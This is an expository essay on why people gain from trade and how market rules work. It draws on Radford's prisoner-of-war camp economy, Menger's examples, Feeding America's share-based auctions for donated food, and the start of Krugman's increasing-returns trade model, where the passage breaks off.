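# Market mechanisms: why people gain from trading, and when the rules resist manipulation

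## What a market mechanism is and why people trade

A market mechanism is a fixed set of rules under which agents exchange what they hold. An agent is a person, firm or trading program that makes choices in the market. The rules set who may trade, what offers they can make, and how offers turn into exchanges and payments. Cattle auctions, stock exchanges and websites for second-hand goods all have such rules.

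People commonly claim that both sides of a trade gain because they differ in their holdings (the goods, money or time they own), wants, abilities or risks. They also claim that markets let strangers coordinate in the open and are hard to manipulate. Manipulation means moving a price or an outcome away from what honest trading would produce, for one's own gain. Anomaly and Brennan (2013), in their encyclopedia entry *Markets and Economic Theory*, call cooperation, rather than competition, the central feature of the market order. They trace the benefits of trade to two sources: people differ in their tastes and talents, and people who specialise produce more. The first source is easiest to study where nobody produces anything.

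### Trade in a prison camp

British officers in Italian and German prison camps lived in nearly that kind of economy during the Second World War. Radford (1945) described it in *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp*, about three months after his own release. His camps usually held 1,200 to 2,500 men. The Red Cross sent each man a parcel of tinned milk, jam, butter, biscuits, corned beef, chocolate and sugar, and in normal times 25 or 50 cigarettes a week. Nobody had to work for these goods, and everyone got roughly the same. Only private parcels from home, which varied in number and depended on the post, made some men richer than others.

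Trading began almost at once. In a typical early deal, a non-smoker gave a smoking friend his cigarette ration in exchange for a chocolate ration. Within about a month the prisoners were pricing everything in cigarettes, and men walked through the huts calling out offers such as "cheese for seven". Even non-smokers accepted cigarettes, because they could trade them later for something else.

Radford's article is one participant's recollection, with scattered prices rather than a continuous record. That makes it good evidence of how the market grew but weaker evidence of how well it worked. It is especially useful because the parcels were nearly equal, so differences in wealth cannot explain most of the trade.

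### One swap in numbers

To put invented figures on the non-smoker's deal, suppose he would give up as many as 12 cigarettes for one more chocolate ration, and his friend would accept as few as 4 for it. These are their reservation values, meaning the highest price a buyer would pay and the lowest a seller would accept. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Supply and demand* gives eBay as a modern example, where a bidder can enter a secret maximum price and a seller a secret minimum.

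At a price of 8 cigarettes, the non-smoker pays 4 fewer than he was prepared to, and the smoker gets 4 more than he needed to be persuaded. At a price of 5 the non-smoker gains 7 and the smoker 1. Above 12 the non-smoker walks away, and below 4 the smoker does. For any price p in between, the two gains add up to

(12 − p) + (p − 4) = 8.

The price determines how the two men split the gain, but the total gain depends only on the difference between their reservation values. Economists call this total the gains from trade. It measures what each man would have given up, not who enjoyed the deal more. The men trade because a cigarette is worth far more to the smoker than to his friend. Both also know how much they like chocolate. A later section covers the harder problem people face when they have to guess what an object is worth.

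The figures 12 and 4 are also examples of a marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good a person would give up for one more unit of another. This rate changes with what the person already has. CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can* gives the example of Karim, a worker who cares about free time and spending money. With 15 hours of free time a day and €540 to spend, he would give up €94 for a sixteenth hour. The next three hours are worth €70, €53 and €41 to him. Once he has 19 hours and €282, another hour is worth only €32. He gives up less money for each extra hour because he has more free time and less money than before.

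### Why trade stops when the rates are equal

Suppose one person values a chocolate ration at r cigarettes and another values it at s, with r larger than s. If the first buys a small quantity d of chocolate from the second at a price of p cigarettes per ration, the first gains (r − p) × d and the second gains (p − s) × d, for a total of (r − s) × d. Any price strictly between s and r leaves both better off.

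If r and s are equal, the total gain is zero. Any price that helps the buyer hurts the seller by the same amount, and vice versa, so no small swap can help both. The argument is limited to small swaps because a large one would change r and s along the way, as Karim's hours show.

Trading therefore tends to narrow the gap between the two men's rates, which is what made them want to trade. Each chocolate ration the non-smoker buys makes him a little less keen on the next, and each one the smoker sells makes him a little less willing to part with another. They stop when their rates meet or when one of them runs out. Running out is quite likely here, because the non-smoker may still want chocolate at the going rate after he has traded his last cigarette.

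Wentworth's essay *What's A "Market"?* extends the argument to any number of people and goods. Whenever two agents have different rates, some swap between them helps both. Once all such swaps have happened, every agent has the same rates, and these shared rates are the market prices. They can all be expressed in terms of one reference good. Ten goods make 45 pairs, so a trader who kept a separate rate for each pair would have to remember 45 rates. With cigarettes as the reference good, nine prices are enough. The prisoners found this out for themselves, and Radford notes that nobody quoted corned beef in terms of sugar.

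Wentworth counts anything that reaches equal rates as a market, including a central planner who gets there by calculation and even physical objects that have settled at one temperature. Several readers objected that this leaves out voluntary exchange, and the objection seems right for judging market mechanisms. Equal rates describe the point where people can gain nothing more from trading, and the hard part is finding rules that bring them there.

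Economists call a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off a Pareto improvement. In Macmillan's *Efficiency in Markets*, another textbook, Elaine trades Jerry a pancake for a bowl of cereal, and both end up better off. An allocation is Pareto-efficient when no such change remains. This is a modest standard because it takes the starting holdings as given, however unequal. A camp in which one man owned every tin and cared about nobody else would be Pareto-efficient.

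A trade that both parties want is a Pareto improvement only if it leaves no one else worse off. In Radford's camp, some of the heavier smokers sold so much of their food that they became malnourished. Each sale suited the buyer and, in his own judgment, the seller. But the malnourished men then drew on the hospital's depleted food reserves, and the camp banned all trade in German rations for a time.

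### Same tastes, different holdings

The smoker and the non-smoker want different things. People with identical wants can gain from trade too, as the economist Carl Menger showed in *Principles of Economics* (1871). Menger was answering Adam Smith, who had left open why humans have a propensity to barter. Menger's reply was that people do not trade for the pleasure of it. Two neighbouring farmers with barns full of the same barley could pass bushels back and forth all day, and they never do. (Identical countries can still gain once they produce as well as swap, which is a case for later.)

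He then imagined two frontiersmen in a remote forest who have the same needs. A first horse keeps a man's family alive and is worth 50 to him. A second, which gives them an adequate diet, is worth 40. The third hauls timber (30), the fourth is for pleasure (20), the fifth is a spare (10), and a sixth is worth nothing. Each man values cows on the same scale. One man, A, has six horses and one cow. His neighbour, B, has one horse and six cows. They swap horses for cows one for one. The table shows A's side of the trade, and B's figures are the same with the animals reversed.

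| Swap | Horse A gives up | Cow A receives | A's gain | Worth of all A's animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 200 |
| First | 0 | 40 | 40 | 240 |
| Second | 10 | 30 | 20 | 260 |
| Third | 20 | 20 | 0 | 260 |
| Fourth | 30 | 10 | −20 | 240 |
| Fifth | 40 | 0 | −40 | 200 |

Each man gains most from the first swap and less from the second. The third adds nothing, because by then each man values a horse and a cow equally, which is the equal-rates condition again. Further swaps would make both men worse off, and after five in total neither would have gained anything over his starting position. A tenth tin of jam is worth less to someone than the first, and that alone is enough for two men with the same taste for jam to trade if they start with different amounts of it.

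All this assumes what economists usually call a preference for mixtures over extremes. If a person likes two bundles of goods equally, a blend of the two is at least as good as either. Karim's figures satisfy this assumption. He is indifferent between 15 hours with €540 and 20 hours with €250, and he likes 17 hours with €376 just as much. The bundle halfway between the first two is 17.5 hours with €395. It has more time and more money than the third bundle, so he must prefer it to all three.

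CORE Econ calls the assumption reasonable, and for food and leisure it generally is. It can fail where half of something is useless. Radford's fellow prisoners learned to make a strong liquor from raisins and sugar. Suppose a batch took ten boxes of raisins and two would-be brewers had five each. Swapping a single box might help neither of them, but both could gain if one sold his whole stock to the other. A reader of Wentworth's essay points out that without an assumption of this sort, trading may stop at equal rates even though a better allocation is available.

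### The fixed framework

A trader's outside situation is everything about the trader that the market's rules do not set, including holdings, wants, abilities, risks and stakes held elsewhere. In Radford's camp, one man could speak Urdu and others could not, which mattered for trade with the Indian prisoners. The camp restaurant had to carry stocks of food, so a general fall in prices would hurt it even on days when it did not trade.

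The rules of a market form its fixed framework. Anomaly and Brennan describe market exchange as voluntary within bounds set by an initial assignment of rights and the rules of contract. These bounds can usefully be split into four parts.

The first part is ownership, because people can only sell what they own. A man owned his parcel, but both law and opinion in the camp barred trade in Red Cross toilet articles, which went only to men in real need. The second part is the set of permitted offers. A man could propose any exchange on the notice boards, but the camp shop allowed only sales for cigarettes, not barter. Representatives of the Senior British Officer ran the shop without profit. The third part is a pricing rule, which sets the terms of each trade. In private deals two men agreed on a price, while the shop sold food at standard prices without haggling. The fourth part is enforcement,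 meaning whatever makes people deliver what they agreed to.

"Fixed" means that no trader can change these rules by trading. A prisoner who sold fifty tins of jam at once would lower the price of jam without changing the rules for selling it. The rules can still change over time. At a large camp in Bavaria, a few British prisoners gained access to the French, who paid high prices for the coffee extract that the tea-drinking British sold cheaply. Public opinion turned against these profits, and the British compound moved to quotas and accredited representatives. Radford reports that unauthorised traders soon got round the arrangement.

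The camp's attempt at price control ended similarly. The shop drew up a scale of recommended prices and took over the notice boards, where the authorities could cross out any advertisement more than 5 per cent off the scale. In August 1944 supplies of both parcels and cigarettes halved. Some foods gained value and others lost it, but the scale did not keep up. Sellers moved to a black market, and the authorities eventually gave up. The traders avoided the 5 per cent rule without changing it, because a market's rules limit trade only where they are enforced.

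### Who enforced the deals

Radford describes no court for private bargains. A swap on the spot hardly needs one, since each man can see what he is getting. Credit has more need of one, and Radford thought it entered into many transactions, perhaps most. The notice boards carried each advertiser's name and room number, so a cheat was easy to find, and a bad name would lose him later business. A dealer called Sam paid for sugar rations days before the Saturday issue and entered each deal in a book. The price of treacle fell while he was holding a large stock, and then a surprise delivery of parcels upset prices again. He paid everyone in full out of his capital and went out of business. The Senior British Officer, who had real authority, backed the shop and its price rules.

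These supports sometimes failed. Several standing contracts to supply bread for cigarettes broke down when the price of bread rose. Reputation also depends on people staying in one place. In the memoir *Camp Money (Lagergeld)*, a former prisoner recalls buying a watch from an American for eight bars of chocolate. The American was moved to another compound after receiving one bar and never received the other seven.

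Trade in other camps depended heavily on who held authority. According to NZETC's *Rackets and Resistance*, part of a New Zealand war history, the Senior British Officer in at least two officers' camps let only selected officers barter with the guards, and only for intelligence or escape equipment. At Lamsdorf, a razor gang intimidated the prisoners' own officials for a while. Some trade can continue under a gang, but it is hard to call the rules fixed when the gang can change them by force.

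### Notice boards and middlemen

In the first weeks, prices varied by location. In one transit camp, the price of a tin of salmon differed by two cigarettes in twenty between one end of a hut and the other. Stories circulated of a padre who set out with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes and came back with a complete parcel in addition to what he started with.

In the permanent camps every bungalow then put up an "Exchange and Mart" board, where men listed what they wanted and what they offered. Someone crossed off each completed deal, so anyone could see recent prices. Radford says prices across the camp then tended toward equality. One trader visited every board several times a day and made a living from the price differences that remained.

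An example from CORE Econ's unit on supply and demand shows how a single visible price can increase the gains from trade. Students want to buy and sell second-hand copies of a textbook. The keenest buyer would pay about $20 and the twentieth $10, while the most willing seller would accept a little over $2 and the twentieth $7. At $8 there are 24 willing buyers and 24 willing sellers, and the last of each values a copy at exactly $8. The gaps between buyers' and sellers' reservation values over those 24 sales add up to about $216 in gains. If students had to find each other by word of mouth, and only the twelve keenest on each side managed it, the gains would be about $162, a quarter less.

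Middlemen in the camp earned their living by connecting buyers with sellers. Some moved goods between places with different prices. The Urdu speaker bought meat from the Sikhs and sold them butter and jam. Others bought goods and held them until the price rose. The guards issued bread on Mondays and Thursdays, and the price of a ration rose from seven cigarettes to eight or more by the night before the next issue, so a man who could wait made at least one cigarette per ration. The board-reading trader used both methods, starting with about fifty cigarettes, and smoked his profits. Sam instead sold advances against the next Saturday's sugar, and his failure shows that this was risky.

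Most prisoners disliked the middlemen and put their profits down to sharp practice. Menger had already argued that a person who brings about a worthwhile exchange adds to the satisfaction of wants just as a farmer does. Exchange has costs, such as transport, storage and lost time, which reduce the gains and sometimes prevent a trade. Radford mostly agrees, and he observes that nearly every prisoner dealt with a middleman at some point, knowingly or not.

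Menger's defence is strongest where newcomers can enter the trade. As more men entered the Indian trade, prices in the Indian wing moved towards those elsewhere, and the first trader's margin shrank. But Radford also suspected price rings among the professionals, who cooperated with one another and did not welcome competitors. Traders who can keep others out have a reason to preserve the price gap they profit from. Radford admits he knew little about how the professionals worked, so his account doesn't show whether competition or exclusion was more common.

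### What people ask of a mechanism

A camp market can develop without anyone designing it. Economists who design markets or judge existing ones usually start from a list of requirements, five of which matter most for the cases that follow.

- Voluntary participation: no agent expects to end up worse off by taking part than by staying away, as a prisoner who ignores the notice board still has his parcel.
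- No outside subsidy: what some traders pay in covers what others receive, and nobody outside the market has to make up a shortfall.
- Efficiency: the share of the possible gains from trade that the market actually realises, so that the textbook sale with 12 introductions instead of 24 scores 75 per cent.
- Strategy-proofness: no trader can do better than by stating true values, so a man who would part with his cheese for five cigarettes has nothing to gain by calling out seven.
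- Transparency: traders know the rules, can see the prices, and can check afterwards that the result followed from both.

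## Food banks that bid for donated food

Menger's two frontiersmen had the same wants and still gained from trade, because one had too many horses and the other too many cows. American food banks, the regional charities that supply food pantries and soup kitchens, are in a similar position. They all want to feed poor people, but they differ in what local farms, factories and shops already give them, so a truckload of potatoes can be a great help to one and a nuisance to another.

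Feeding America, a nonprofit with a network of about 210 food banks, allocates truckloads of food donated by large manufacturers and retailers. Until 2005 it used a queue. Since then, food banks have bid for the loads in auctions, using a currency that buys nothing else. The fullest account is *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017) by the University of Chicago economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the system.

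### The queue

Feeding America kept a list of food banks, with those that had received the least food relative to their area's need at the top. It measured need with a figure called the Goal Factor, based mainly on how many poor people lived in the area. When a donor offered a load, staff contacted the food bank at the top of the list and gave it four to six hours to answer. A food bank that accepted had to collect the load at its own expense. If it refused, Feeding America moved it down the list as though it had accepted. The penalty was meant to discourage refusals, because donors wanted their warehouses cleared and might stop offering food that nobody collected.

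The queue worked well by its own standard. A food bank with 1 per cent more need received, on average, 1.01 per cent more pounds of food. But the queue counted a pound of crisps the same as a pound of frozen chicken, and it had two larger faults.

One problem was that loads went to food banks that had little use for them. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food that passed through the food banks and knew little about the rest. The standard example was Idaho, where the food bank kept getting offers of potatoes. In Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025), Prendergast recalls its director complaining that he already had a warehouse full and was "sick of potatoes". Eggs or milk sent to a food bank with full fridges would probably spoil.

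The system was also slow, because only one food bank at a time could consider a load. The economist Altmann writes in *Choice by Design* that a load went back to the donor after about ten offers. Food banks corrected some of the mistakes themselves by passing food to one another. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2015) reports that they were sharing 86 million pounds a year this way when the redesign began. But directors mostly shared with other directors they knew well, and they had no equivalent of the camp notice board.

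### Why the committee chose artificial money

In 2004 Feeding America set up a committee of food bank directors, its own staff and four University of Chicago academics. Asking food banks what they wanted would not have helped much, because all of them would have asked for cereal. Their requests would have been informative only if asking for one food meant giving up another.

Using real money would have forced that choice, and food banks already charge local pantries for some food. But a food bank's budget would have depended on its fund-raising, and food banks in the poorest areas might have had the least to spend. The committee decided to issue a currency, called shares, that food banks could spend only in Feeding America's auctions. Food banks could then choose their own food, while Feeding America decided how much each could spend.

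Food banks bid with shares, which have no use except in later auctions. Such currencies are rare. Some business schools give students points to bid for places on popular courses, and American company towns once paid wages in scrip that workers spent at the company store. The cigarettes Radford described also served as money, but prisoners could smoke them.

Several directors disliked the idea of a market. John Arnold, who ran a food bank in western Michigan and sat on the committee, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." As the discussions went on, the objection became a more specific fear that the details of markets tend to favour the strong. A large food bank with dozens of workers could watch the auctions all day and outbid a small one with two or three employees, and food banks near big food companies might take all the best loads. Much of the design addresses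 these fears.

### How the Choice System works

The new mechanism, called the Choice System, started in July 2005. Feeding America gave each food bank an opening budget of shares in proportion to its Goal Factor, which the committee had revised. Prendergast's 2015 draft gives the new formula as

Goal Factor = (0.73 × P + 0.22 × N + 0.05 × R) ÷ (the same sum for the whole United States),

where P is the number of people in the area below the poverty line, N the number between the line and 185 per cent of it, and R everyone else. The weights reflect how often each group uses pantries and soup kitchens. A person below the poverty line counts almost 15 times as much as a person in the top group.

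Each weekday Feeding America lists the available truckloads on a website, with their contents, weight and location. A load usually weighs 25,000 to 30,000 pounds. Food banks submit sealed bids, which other bidders cannot see. The auctions close at noon and 4 p.m. Central Time, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Feeding America posts every load at least two hours before bidding closes. This rule and the sealed bids addressed the worry that large food banks would assign someone to wait and bid at the last second.

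At midnight Feeding America returns the day's spent shares to all the food banks, again in proportion to Goal Factor. If they spend 10,000 shares in a day, a food bank with 1 per cent of the total Goal Factor receives 100. The market therefore needs no outside subsidy of shares, and heavy spending by one food bank raises the others' budgets. Prendergast recalls a director's delight on realising that if Los Angeles spent heavily on frozen chicken, the other food banks would get its shares that night. Feeding America also adjusts the total number of shares as the total weight of food changes, so that past prices remain a useful guide to bidding. Food banks can save shares indefinitely, but Feeding America stops adding to a balance once it reaches 200,000.

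Small food banks, those below the median Goal Factor, can borrow enough shares interest-free to bid for a highly desired load. They repay the loan with at least half of each night's allocation. Food banks can also bid jointly and split a truckload. Chicago Booth Magazine's *How Do You Help Food Banks Get Exactly the Food They Need?* gives the example of Idaho, Montana and North Dakota each taking a third of a load of yogurt. Directors who found the bidding daunting could ask a Feeding America employee to bid for them.

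The system also allows negative prices. A food bank can bid as low as minus 2,000 shares, meaning it would receive 2,000 shares for taking the load. Under the queue, staff had to pressure food banks to take unwanted food. Now the load goes to whichever food bank asks for the fewest shares. At first Feeding America allowed negative bids only from a load's second day, so that small food banks that did not check the site daily would not miss them. It later dropped the delay.

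According to Prendergast's 2017 article, the rule excluded produce. There was so much produce that negative prices for it might have pushed a day's total spending below zero, turning the midnight payout into a deduction. But the article also lists produce among the loads that typically sold at negative prices, so the exclusion may not always have applied.

A food bank can auction its own surplus food for shares. The designers called this food Maroon pounds and set a 10 per cent tax on the sales, reasoning that a food bank with food to sell probably had more than enough. The tax was meant to fund a Fairness and Equity Committee of three food bank directors, which could raise a food bank's Goal Factor by up to 50 per cent for up to three years after an event such as a hurricane or a factory closure.

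Food banks practised on a demonstration version for three months. They also voted on the proposal, which passed by a wide margin.

### Two food banks and two truckloads

Suppose food bank A has a warehouse full of potatoes and food bank B has few local donors. They have equal Goal Factors and 100 shares each. Feeding America has one truckload of potatoes and one of cereal. The potatoes would provide 2,000 meals that A's clients would eat, or 15,000 that B's clients would eat. The cereal would provide 12,000 for A or 18,000 for B. These figures are invented.

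If a queue gives each food bank one load regardless of its contents, A and B are equally likely to get the potatoes. The total is 20,000 meals half the time and 27,000 the other half.

Suppose instead that A and B can bid, and that a saved share will buy either of them another 100 meals on a later day. A would give up as many as 100 shares to get the cereal instead of the potatoes, because the cereal would give it 10,000 more meals. B would give up only 30. Past prices suggest that the cereal will sell for about 60 shares, so A bids 60 for it, and B bids zero for the potatoes and gets them free. At midnight each food bank receives half of the 60 shares, so A ends the day with 30 fewer shares than it started with and B with 30 more.

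| Outcome | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets potatoes, B gets cereal | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| A gets cereal, B gets potatoes | 12,000 | 15,000 | 27,000 |
| Average under the queue | 7,000 | 16,500 | 23,500 |
| Bidding, with each share counted as 100 meals | 9,000 | 18,000 | 27,000 |

A and B both do better than they would on average in the queue. The total number of meals is highest when A gets the cereal, even though B could make better use of either truckload. A gains 10,000 meals by having cereal instead of potatoes, while B gains only 3,000. The shares compensate B for taking the potatoes.

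The example assumes that a share is worth the same to both food banks. If A already had plenty of everything, it might bid 60 shares for the cereal because it had no better use for them. Altmann estimates that the value of an extra share differs by a factor of four across food banks, so the highest bidder is not always the one with the most pressing need. Setting budgets by Goal Factor reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because the formula leaves out what local donors provide.

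### Why winners pay what they bid

The committee debated the price rule. Prendergast argued for a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the runner-up's bid. Under that rule, a food bank bidding on a single load does best to bid its true value, for reasons covered with Google's advertising auctions in a later section. The rest of the group cared more about being able to tell people "you pay what you bid", and chose a first-price auction.

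Because the winner pays its bid, a food bank that bids 100 shares for a load worth 100 shares to it gains nothing by winning. It does better to bid less, by an amount that depends on what it expects others to bid, so the Choice System is not strategy-proof. Suppose the first food bank expects weak competition and bids 50, while another that values the load at 70 bids 55. The load then goes to the food bank that values it less. The website's record of past prices helps food banks guess what others will bid, and one that guesses wrong can try again the next day.

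A second-price rule would not have made the system strategy-proof either. A food bank that wants one load of cereal on a day when three are for sale cannot safely bid its full value on all three, since it might win them all. Both rules were imperfect, and the committee was trying to win over directors who distrusted markets, many of whom had never bid online. Given that aim, its decision seems sensible, though nobody has tested how much it reduced efficiency.

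Food banks can shade their bids most easily when they have few rivals. In Altmann's data from 2014 to 2017, the average load drew 2.8 bidders, and 10 per cent of loads sold at the lowest permitted bid of minus 2,000 shares. A food bank that expects no rival can ask for the full 2,000 shares even if it would have taken the load for nothing. Altmann thinks it highly unlikely that food banks collude to keep prices low, because collusion would hurt other food banks and most managers are strongly public-spirited. If that is right, both the rules and the managers' motives protect the auctions, and the same rules might work less well among bidders who cared only about themselves.

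### What the food banks bought

Prendergast studied 64,570 auctions between 2005 and 2011. Fresh produce sold for about 8 per cent of the price of a typical good and drinks for about 12 per cent, while cereal, nappies and pasta fetched more than three times the typical price. A food bank could get 49 pounds of produce for the price of one pound of cereal. These relative prices were very different from a supermarket's because food banks had so much produce from other donors that an extra pound was worth almost nothing to them. Their marginal rate of substitution, the amount of cereal they would give up for another pound of produce, was therefore very low.

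The extreme prices also let a small market correct imbalances in a larger system. A food bank whose local donors send mostly vegetables can balance its whole warehouse by spending all its shares on cereal and pasta. Prendergast (2016) points out in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that it may therefore be unnecessary to auction all the food.

Prendergast divided the food into a cheaper and a more expensive kind. Under the queue, an average food bank would have received about 1.91 million pounds of the cheaper food and 0.57 million pounds of the more expensive food each year. If they had spent all their shares, food banks that leaned towards the more expensive food would have taken about 1.15 million pounds of the cheaper kind and 0.69 million of the more expensive kind, while the others would have taken 2.30 million and 0.51 million. Compared with the queue, both groups traded at a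 rate of almost seven pounds of cheaper food to one pound of more expensive food.

Food banks that bought the more expensive food left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. The other food banks got 66 per cent more of the cheap food and 10 per cent more of the expensive food than they had under the queue. Arnold, the socialist from Michigan, became one of the system's most enthusiastic users and bought mainly the cheap loads.

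Prendergast could not see food banks' warehouses, so he inferred from their purchases which were "food rich" and which were "food poor". The labels fit what directors reported about their local donors. One group also left shares unspent, which the sorting did not guarantee. Still, a food bank might buy cereal because its clients prefer cereal, not because it has plenty of everything else.

Food banks used some of the safeguards more than others. From 2008 to 2011 about 11 per cent of winning bids used credit. Joint bids won only 1 or 2 per cent of loads, but five food banks made half of their purchases that way. Hardly anyone asked Feeding America to bid for them except when a director was on holiday. By 2017 the fairness committee had never met, because nobody had appealed to it. Altmann later noticed a few food banks whose spending did not match their Goal Factors, and suspects that some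 had asked the committee for more. The largest mismatch was in a known food desert.

The supply of food rose as well. In the first seven months, 192 million pounds passed through the auctions, compared with roughly 140 million in the same part of a normal year. Food banks' own surpluses accounted for 12 million pounds of this. Donors had a new reason to give, since food banks usually collected loads within 12 hours, whereas loads had sometimes waited three days before. Prendergast concedes in his 2015 draft that it is hard to prove how much of the longer-run growth the auctions caused. The timing suggests that they contributed, but there was no similar network that kept the old queue to compare with.

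Valuing the better allocation in money requires a dollar value for a share, which has no official exchange rate. In Chicago Booth's *Market Forces Can Help Fill Food Banks*, Prendergast explains how to derive one from the bids. A Chicago food bank will bid less for potatoes in Colorado than for the same potatoes in Iowa because the drive is longer. An extra mile costs about 80 cents, so the gap between the bids shows what a share is worth in dollars. The essay estimated the gain at about $70 million a year. Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, raised the estimate to $115 million, a 21 per cent increase in the value of the food, with another $16 million saved on transport. Small food banks received 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition.

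### Where the gains come from

Prendergast helped design the system, so a second estimate from someone who did not is useful. Altmann obtained Feeding America's records of 26,617 auctions held from January 2014 to October 2017, including the losing bids.

What a food bank wants depends on what is already in its warehouse. The records do not include this, so Altmann infers it from the bidding. After a food bank wins a load of some type, its chance of bidding on the same type falls by 35 per cent over the following days, compared with 3 per cent for other types. It then returns to bidding as it gives the food away, so a food bank that returns quickly is probably emptying its shelves quickly. Altmann uses these patterns to estimate each food bank's stocks and storage costs, and then works out what a load must have been worth to the food bank for its bid to make sense.

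He then uses his estimated model of the food banks to simulate the old queue. He measures welfare as the value that food banks place on what they receive, converted into tons of food a day. On this scale, zero is the value they would get if Feeding America gave out nothing, and 320 tons is the average daily supply under the Choice System. He changes one rule at a time to separate the causes of the gain.

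| Simulated rules | Welfare, in equivalent tons a day |
|---|---|
| Old queue, with about ten offers per load | 215 |
| Same queue, but offers continue through every food bank | 232 |
| Auctions, one load at a time | 270 |
| Choice System, with many loads auctioned together | 320 |

The total gain is equivalent to about 105 more tons of food a day, an increase of 32.7 per cent over the 320 tons. Letting every food bank consider each load accounts for 16 per cent of the gain, and letting them bid to show how strongly they want it accounts for 36 per cent.

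The remaining 48 per cent comes from batching, or offering many loads at the same time. A food bank that sees one load at a time may take some tinned soup in the morning and have no room for the beans it needs more in the afternoon. In the simulated queue, food banks were about three times as willing to accept any given load, because they did not know when the next offer would come. This matters for other charities, many of which already let food banks refuse loads but still offer them one at a time. Altmann's 95 per cent ranges are wide, at 16 to 83 tons for batching and 4 to 66 for bidding, so it is uncertain which has the larger effect.

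On average across the simulations, 87.9 per cent of food banks were better off under the Choice System. Those that lost tended to have below-average need. Under the queue, they had apparently accepted almost anything that others turned down, and so benefited from its faults. No food bank's loss was statistically significant.

Altmann also tried handing out loads at random in proportion to need, and letting food banks refuse only when their stocks were higher than any level they had reached under the Choice System. This did worse than giving out no food at all, because unwanted loads filled the warehouses and took money and volunteers' time to store. Voluntary participation, which here means the right to refuse a load, mattered more than any of the refinements in the table.

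### What these estimates assume

Altmann's simulations hold the supply of donations fixed, so the true gain is larger if the auctions attracted more food, as Prendergast believes. Altmann leaves out fresh produce because Feeding America stopped distributing it through the auctions partway through the period. The simulations also mostly ignore joint bids and the resale of surpluses. Altmann assumes that food from Feeding America and food from local donors are perfect substitutes, and that food banks bid sensibly, with accurate beliefs about their chances of winning.

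The result depends on such choices. An earlier draft by Altmann put the gain at 17.1 per cent, about half the current figure. Altmann reports that the estimated benefits rose when he changed the model to let food banks respond to full shelves by giving out more food and asking local donors for less, so they can save their shares for what they cannot easily get nearby. He also gives extra weight to food banks with higher Goal Factors, and without those weights the gain falls to 27 per cent.

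Altmann has no bids from before 2005, so these comparisons use a simulation of the old queue. Prendergast reached 21 per cent with earlier data and a different method, which makes it more likely that the gain was real and fairly large, though its exact size is much less certain. Both men measure value by what food banks will bid, which reflects managers' judgment of what clients need, so neither estimate measures hunger directly.

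### Why shares keep their value, and where the system strains

Prendergast gives two reasons why artificial money works here when it is so rare elsewhere. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that finds nothing it wants will not have to wait long. Food banks also expect to bid for years, so it is worthwhile to save shares. Shares would be much less useful in a market that opened only once, because any left over at the end would be worthless.

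The first of these conditions has weakened. Discount shops now buy much of the surplus that manufacturers used to donate, and Prendergast says in the Chicago Booth essay that the quality of donated food has fallen and some wealthier food banks have basically dropped out. The average price fell from 0.17 shares per pound over the system's first years to 0.06 in 2014, apparently because the mix of food changed. By then a quarter of loads sold at negative prices, up from about 5 per cent in 2010 and 2011. Prendergast thinks the system needs some redesign.

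Produce was a problem from the start because it spoils while food banks wait for an auction to close. In 2015 Feeding America was moving it to a separate platform that gives it to whoever can collect it fastest. With a load of ripe tomatoes, the spoilage from a day's delay may outweigh the benefit of finding the food bank that wants it most.

Food banks still bid for the rest. In late 2025 KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* described a morning of bidding by Daryle Bascom, chief operations officer of a food bank in Columbia, Missouri. Baby formula was scarce because a government shutdown had disrupted the programmes that usually supply it. Bascom won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares. A food bank in New York won the formula for 40,000 shares, more than Bascom had in his account.

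## Identical countries that still gain from trade

Menger's frontiersmen had the same wants but different animals, and food banks receive different donations from their local donors. Two countries with the same tastes, technology and resources are a harder test of the claim that traders must be in different situations.

Suppose two countries each have 100 hours of labour. Making any good takes 20 hours of set-up, for tools and training, and then one hour per unit. People in both countries want equal numbers of cups and plates. A country on its own spends 40 hours on set-up, which leaves 60 hours to make 30 cups and 30 plates. If one country makes only cups and the other only plates, each spends 20 hours on set-up and makes 80 units. They then swap 40 cups for 40 plates, so each country has 40 of each.

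| | Hours spent on set-up, both countries | Units made, both countries | Each country ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 80 | 120 | 30 cups and 30 plates |
| Specialising and trading | 40 | 160 | 40 cups and 40 plates |

Each country gets a third more of both goods for the same work. The gain comes from the 40 hours of set-up that the two countries no longer duplicate. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, meaning that a producer who makes more needs less work per unit. Making 30 cups takes 50 hours, or 1.67 hours each, while making 80 cups takes 100 hours, or 1.25 hours each.

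Before they specialise, the two countries have nothing worth swapping, like Menger's farmers with their barns full of barley. Specialising slightly would not help either, because both countries already give up one cup for each extra plate when they move an hour of labour. A country gains only by closing a whole production line. The prisoners with five boxes of raisins each faced the same kind of problem.

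The countries also have to choose different goods. If both make cups, each has 80 cups and no plates, which is worse than not specialising. Prices can help, because plates would be so scarce that anyone who switched to making them could charge a lot. Each country also has to trust the other to deliver, since a country that has stopped making plates will be short of them if its partner backs out.

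### Krugman's model

In *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade* (1980), Paul Krugman built this idea into a model of whole economies to explain why rich countries with similar resources trade so much with one another and often sell each other similar products.

In the model, labour is the only input, and making x units of a good takes

α + βx

hours, where α is the set-up and β is the labour per unit. There are many possible goods, and everyone gets the same satisfaction, or utility, from them:

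U = c₁^θ + c₂^θ + … + cₙ^θ,

where each c is the amount a person consumes of one good, n is the number of goods on sale, and θ is between 0 and 1. Because θ is below 1, each extra unit of the same good adds less than the one before, so people like variety. A lower θ means that the goods are poorer substitutes for one another.

Each firm makes one good and sets its own price. No firm copies another's good, because inventing a new variety costs no more than copying one and gives the firm customers of its own. The rest of the argument has three steps, in which w is the hourly wage.

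1. When a firm raises its price by 1 per cent, it loses about 1/(1 − θ) per cent of its sales. Its most profitable price is therefore p = βw/θ, which is above the cost of making one more unit.
2. New firms enter as long as there is profit to make. Entry stops when revenue only just covers the wage bill, and at that point each firm makes x = αθ/(β(1 − θ)) units.
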